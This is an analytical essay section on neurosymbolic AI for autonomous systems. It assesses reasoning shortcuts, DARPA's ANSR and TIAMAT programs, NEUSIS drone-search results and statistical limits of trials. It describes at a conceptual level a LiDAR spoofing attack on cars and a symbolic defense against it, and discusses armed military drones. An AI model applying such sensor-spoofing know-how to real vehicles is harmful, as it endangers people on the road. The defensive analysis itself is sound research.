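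The symbolic program was still useful. On questions about family relationships and pictures of objects, Gemini with the program was more accurate than Gemini reasoning in words, and its accuracy fell less as the questions became more complex.

The paper isn't a reply to Velasquez, but it bears on his claim about cost. He and his co-authors hoped that symbolic knowledge would make it unnecessary to train large models. Stein and colleagues keep the symbols but depend on large models. Their approach reduces task-specific training but doesn't help a drone that cannot run a large model on board. Stein and colleagues accept that such cases may need small specialized models and suggest distilling these from foundation models.

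Two of Velasquez's co-authors, Neel Bhatt and Ufuk Topcu, have since built a prompted system. *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Bhatt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes cars that tell each other in plain language what they see. Each car weighs the messages by how much they reduce its uncertainty, and an off-the-shelf vision-language model decides whether to merge, wait or yield. The researchers trained no new model and tested the system in a driving simulator.

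### Right answers from wrong concepts

Interpretability is supposed to be a strength of hybrids because a person can read the symbols behind a decision. That helps only if the symbols mean what their names suggest, which is not the case in a reasoning shortcut, where a hybrid gives right answers from wrong concepts.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its training images are labeled only "stop" and "go", the network can swap the two concepts and still stop every time it should, since either one triggers the rule. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, it will give a red light as the reason. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive at pedestrians because it mistakes them for red lights.

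More data removes some shortcuts. Suppose a network learns to read digits only from their sums, and its training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Sixty assignments of the values 0 to 9 to the four digits make both sums correct, but only one is intended. Adding the example 4 + 2 = 6 leaves six assignments, and adding 2 + 2 = 4 leaves only the intended one. In the driving example, no number of stop-or-go images would help, because the rule treats the two concepts identically. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to such symmetries.

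Shortcuts are also hard to detect from a system's answers alone, as *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) pointed out. Stein and colleagues therefore checked the symbols on questions that the trained hybrid had answered correctly and the prompted one had not. The trained hybrid had the right symbols in 0% of these cases for family relationships, 14% for pictures of objects and 16% for leaves.

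Those figures come from cases selected because the two hybrids disagreed, so they are not overall rates. Some of these cases reflect a faulty program rather than an ambiguous rule. In one family story, the program could not derive the answer from the true facts, and the trained network supplied a false fact that let the program reach it. Marconato and colleagues report shortcuts in many benchmarks but say their frequency in real applications is hard to gauge.

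For leaves, the check relied on human judges. Most rejected the trained hybrid's description of a leaf's edge (59%) and shape (60%), although they often disagreed with each other too. The experiment measured whether people accept the symbols, but not whether the symbols help anyone predict or correct the system, which matters more for trust.

The surest remedy is to label some of the concepts directly, which takes time and money. Engineers can also train the network on a second task that breaks the symmetry. The ambulance rule would do this if the network learned it from the start. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses prototypes, which tie each concept to a few labeled examples. Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that avoids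 substantial labeling.

This puts two of Velasquez's claims in tension. Shortcuts arise when nobody labels the concepts directly, but skipping those labels is one of the main ways hybrids save data. A drone whose network learned "person" from labeled images will make ordinary mistakes, but its training doesn't reward swapping people with power lines. The deep integration DARPA prefers, in which the symbols emerge during training, is more prone to shortcuts.

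Hybrids that learn shortcuts can still be useful. Their answers can be just as accurate, and many designs still guarantee that the output obeys the rules as applied to the learned symbols. But shortcuts make the explanations, and any reuse of the concepts under new rules, less reliable.

### Using symbols to check perception

Symbols can also help expose perception errors. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) examines an attack on cars that combine a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The attacker shifts an object in the LiDAR data along the camera's line of sight. Because the object stays in almost the same place in the image, the usual consistency check passes, even for shifts of more than 40 meters.

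Their defense compares two lists of relationships between objects, such as which vehicle is in front of which. A foundation model infers one list from the camera image, and geometric rules produce the other from the LiDAR data. In the simulated scene they present in detail, an attacker had moved a van, and the two lists disagreed about where the van was relative to a truck.

This is a promising way to check symbols independently, which a proof cannot do, but it is a feasibility study. Hallyburton and Pajic give no rates of detection or false alarms, so we cannot tell whether their method beats a network that simply estimates distance from the image. They acknowledge that noisy data could lead to wrong conclusions and that foundation models are slow for use in a moving vehicle. The method would also miss a shift that left all the listed relationships unchanged.

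### Benchmarks that suit hybrids

Much of the evidence about hybrids comes from puzzles with complete, correct rules. At a November 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, 23 researchers criticized the field for relying on tasks such as adding handwritten digits. In their report, *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, one working group warned of benchmarks that "appear favourable" to neurosymbolic methods but miss the complexity of real problems. The participants wanted tests with incomplete rules, and one group also wanted tests with small datasets and unfamiliar conditions.

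The criticism applies to evidence on both sides. Stein and colleagues' first dataset and a standard example in research on shortcuts are both digit-addition tasks. The criticism applies less to PhysORD, whose data came from a real vehicle, although it only predicted recorded drives and never controlled a vehicle.

The seminar's robotics group pointed to work in which encoding constraints raised a system's success rate from 20% to 40%. This is a large improvement, but the system still failed most of the time.

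## What the DARPA programs tested

DARPA planned to end ANSR with a much harder test than adding digits or predicting recorded drives. A person would choose an area of a dense, changing city, and a drone would survey it without further human help. The drone would build a "common operating picture", a shared map of who and what is where and which routes are safe. In its 2022 call, DARPA wrote that neither machine learning nor symbolic reasoning could do this alone. The drone would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can cover weapons. A person would oversee the payload's use, but DARPA still wanted strong guarantees that the drone would avoid collisions and complete its mission.

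### How DARPA set up ANSR

The work had four technical areas, for which DARPA named the teams in September 2023.

| Technical area | Job | Teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | Build hybrids for perception, planning and control | UCLA, University of Central Florida, SRI International, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
| Specification and assurance | Gather evidence that the hybrids behave correctly, and estimate the remaining risk | SRI International, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace |
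| Demonstration platforms | Supply the missions and the systems to run them on | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
| Evaluation | Measure performance and attack the assurance claims | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

Four of the teams that build hybrids also work on assuring them, so it matters that a separate organization evaluates them. Part of its job is to change a scene, for example by altering how people and vehicles move, and measure how much performance drops.

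The plan had three phases. Teams would spend 18 months developing separate parts of the mission in simulation, 15 months joining the parts together, and 15 months on live exercises at military sites, with feedback from soldiers. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* quotes the Pentagon's June 2025 budget figures for ANSR: $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, or about $47 million in all. It attributes the drop in 2026 to a budget reorganization and, probably, to the program nearing its end.

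*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes HAMERITT, the simulator that STR and Microsoft built. For the first evaluation, the simulator generated more than 9,000 variations on searches in a suburban neighborhood, varying snow, fog, wind, foliage and camera noise. The drone receives camera images and symbolic information, such as keep-out zones, the odds that a target is in each area, and descriptions like "the red sedan with a garage on its right".

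The first phase tested planning and perception separately. In the planning tests, the simulator reported a target's true location as soon as the target came into the camera's view. In the perception tests, the drone followed a safe path that guaranteed it would see the target. This is a sensible way to find faults in each part, but it means the planning tests did not test symbol grounding.

The simulator also suits hybrids, because STR and Microsoft designed it to supply the symbols that hybrids use. Real military missions come with such symbols too, including maps and no-fly zones. But the simulator's designers control how accurate its symbols are, while a real map may show a street that is now full of rubble.

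### The targets

DARPA wanted hybrids to improve on existing baselines by an order of magnitude and to lose less than 5% of their performance when evaluators altered the scene. It projected that the best existing methods, with a moderate amount of training data, would recognize objects in video with 60% accuracy and activities with 30–40% accuracy or less.

An accuracy of 60% can't rise tenfold, so for object recognition the first target makes sense only as a tenfold cut in errors, from 40% to 4%. The 5% target limits how far performance may fall, whatever level it starts from, so a drone that found 30% of its targets in familiar scenes and 29% in altered ones would meet it.

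Neither numerical target is a safety standard, since a hybrid could meet both even if its safety case failed under attack. DARPA listed the validity of assurance claims as a separate measure for the second phase.

### A simulated search by the Monash team

One ANSR team, at Monash University in Australia, has published results for a complete search mission. In *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), a simulated drone had five minutes to find several cars matching descriptions such as "red SUV" in a neighborhood 500 meters square. A find counted if the drone reported the car within five meters of its true position.

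Their system has three parts. Neural networks detect cars in the camera image and classify their type and color. A world model then combines sightings over time and rejects impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. A symbolic planner selects which areas to search and for how long, based on the odds that each contains a target, and plots routes around obstacles and keep-out zones.

NEUSIS found 61.8% of the targets, and the baseline found 29.6%. The baseline combined YOLO-World, a neural object detector, with Fields2Cover, a planner designed for farm vehicles. Fields2Cover is itself symbolic, so the experiment compares an elaborate hybrid with a simple one and doesn't show that hybrids beat pure learning.

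The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it located each car from a single point, the center of the box that the detector drew around it. An early version of Cai and colleagues' own perception system used the same method, and its F1 score rose from 5% to 25% when they switched to averaging over all the visible points on the car. (F1 combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of targets that the system finds.) The same change might have helped the baseline a lot.

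These experiments give better evidence for DARPA's view that background knowledge helps. The researchers tested the planner alone, with perfect detection of any target within 25 meters. When the drone visited areas in random order, it found 21% of the targets. Choosing areas by the stated odds raised this to 44%, and optimizing the order and the time spent in each area raised it to 53%. Adding the world model increased the full system's success rate from 40% to 62%, but it made almost no difference when Fields2Cover was the planner, perhaps because NEUSIS's own routes gave the cameras views of each car from more angles.

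A drone that reports the right car may also report many wrong ones, and its success rate would not show these false alarms. On average, only about 60% of NEUSIS's final reports were correct, which would be alarming in an armed drone. Cai and colleagues' measures did not include collisions or entries into keep-out zones. They gave the system an accurate map of obstacles at the start, and acknowledged that they had tested it only in simulation.

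These are a team's own results, not an evaluator's. Searches found no program-wide results from DARPA or the Applied Physics Laboratory, though some may exist, so there is no basis for calling ANSR as a whole a success or a failure. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* describes a $5.4 million project to combine foundation models with logic programming, but gives no scores. Vanderbilt University's undated project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, describes the claimed advantages of neurosymbolic AI as plausible for engineered systems but notes that they "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". This lack of evidence is a reason to run a program like ANSR, and NEUSIS alone is too small a test to change the assessment.

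### TIAMAT's bet on crude simulations

Even excellent results in HAMERITT would not establish how well a drone would perform outdoors, because systems can perform differently in simulation and in the physical world. This difference, called the sim-to-real gap, can affect every part of a system. A robot may fail to recognize a road sign in unfamiliar light, plan a route through a door that turns out to be blocked, or slip on mud that the simulator treated as firm ground.

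In DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), which announced TIAMAT, Velasquez argued for less realistic simulators, rather than the more realistic ones usually proposed. When engineers model everything in detail, he said, the system "overfits to the dynamics of the simulation", and nothing in the real world looks exactly like what they modeled.

A walking robot trained in one detailed simulator, where the ground always has the same grip, can learn a gait that depends on that grip. If it trains instead in 50 crude simulators with different levels of grip, that gait will fail in most of them, and the robot has to learn a more general one. Crude simulators also run faster, so the robot gets more practice in the same time. Noorani and colleagues hypothesize that training in many low-fidelity simulations, plus a limited amount of high-fidelity simulation, will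 transfer faster if the simulations share meanings.

They call those shared meanings "semantic anchors". Doors, for example, look different from one building to the next, but all of them provide access. Traffic laws, logic formulas and ordinary language can also serve as anchors, and a person can write them down or the system can infer them. SRI's *Teaching machines to learn like humans could help autonomous systems* uses the example of a chair. A network that has learned what chairs look like may not recognize one without legs, but a system that defines a chair as something to sit on could accept a stack of rocks as one.

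The anchor doesn't remove the grounding problem, however, because the robot still has to judge from its camera whether those rocks would hold a person, which may be harder than recognizing a chair. Anchors also seem to suit some parts of the gap better than others. Knowing what a door is for should help a robot plan, but it won't help it stay upright on mud.

The hypothesis also relies on both symbolic anchors and broader training. Noorani and colleagues say that large language models inspired their expectation that broader training would help, and proponents of scaling would expect the same. If a TIAMAT robot transfers well, the reason may be the varied training rather than the anchors. Testing this would require training the same robot on the same simulations with and without the anchors.

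### The quadruped and the racing car

TIAMAT's goal is for a system to adapt to a new setting within a day. Noorani and colleagues relate this to the Air Force's 24-hour planning window, which is too short for months of training in a detailed simulator. DARPA planned two 18-month phases, the first for transfer between simulations and the second for transfer to real machines. It planned to cut the teams from six to three between the phases. By 2025 Noorani and colleagues counted 14 teams, more than planned, although they list only 13.

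In one of the two competitions, a four-legged robot has to understand a scene and carry out instructions, such as searching a disaster site for injured people in blue shirts. In the simulated round, each team gets a sample instruction and an hour to explore environments it has never seen. The robot then receives a new instruction, and evaluators grade that run. In the physical round, teams have eight hours to practice on the terrain with a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot.

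The other competition uses full-size driverless racing cars. Its organizer, the nonprofit Indy Autonomous Challenge (2024), announced a three-year plan in which software that does well in simulation moves to the track. Racing tests control well because a small error about tire grip has immediate consequences at high speed. Like Noorani and colleagues, the race organizers describe plans rather than results.

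TIAMAT would test Velasquez's neurosymbolic thesis only indirectly. It allows other methods, including robust reinforcement learning, which trains a system to cope with a range of possible conditions. If a team succeeded that way, TIAMAT would have succeeded without supporting the case for neurosymbolic AI.

The competition also does not test verification. The likely measures for the simulated round include how long a robot takes to adapt and how accurately it detects and locates objects. A robot could score well on these without any proof of safety, though Berkeley's team plans to use control barrier functions, mathematical constraints that keep a system within safe limits.

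### What a clean record can establish

A live exercise tests a system with real cameras, weather and people, which provides evidence that no proof can. This evidence is limited because failures may be rare and trials are expensive.

Suppose a drone fails on a fraction p of its missions. If the missions are independent, the chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

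> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 300 missions without a failure, the bound is about 1%, as in the earlier example of 300 benchmark trials. A single failure would raise it to about 1.6%. To support a failure rate below one in a million, the drone would need about three million missions without a failure.

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. If a drone flew 9,000 independent HAMERITT missions without a failure, the bound on its failure rate would be about 0.03%. That bound would apply only to conditions like those in the trials, which here means HAMERITT's suburb. The trials also have to be independent with respect to anything that could cause a failure. Three hundred flights over one town in a week of clear weather test the effect of weather little more than one flight would.

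In war, an opponent looks for the conditions in which a drone fails, so its average performance over ordinary missions can be badly misleading. To address this, DARPA's red team deliberately searches for failures. Its results would show how a system can fail but would not measure how often it will.

Same-day adaptation makes it harder to show statistically that a robot is reliable. If a team spent all eight practice hours on 20-minute missions and had no failures in the 24 missions, it could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 12%. Results from before the adaptation may no longer apply, because the robot's behavior has changed. Symbolic structure could help. If only the perception network adapts, earlier proofs about the planner and the fallback still hold, and engineers can spend the day testing the network, although that is still very little time.

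### The baseline in 2026

Trials also have to compare hybrids with current alternatives. DARPA's baselines date from 2022, and YOLO-World from 2024. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, at least on unfamiliar games, so a hybrid that beat the old baselines might not beat a new model.

A fair repeat of the Monash experiment would give a current general-purpose model the same map, keep-out zones and odds as the hybrid, then count the targets each system finds, its false reports and its safety violations. It would also need to limit both systems to the computing power a small drone can carry, because Velasquez's case for hybrids is most plausible under that limit.
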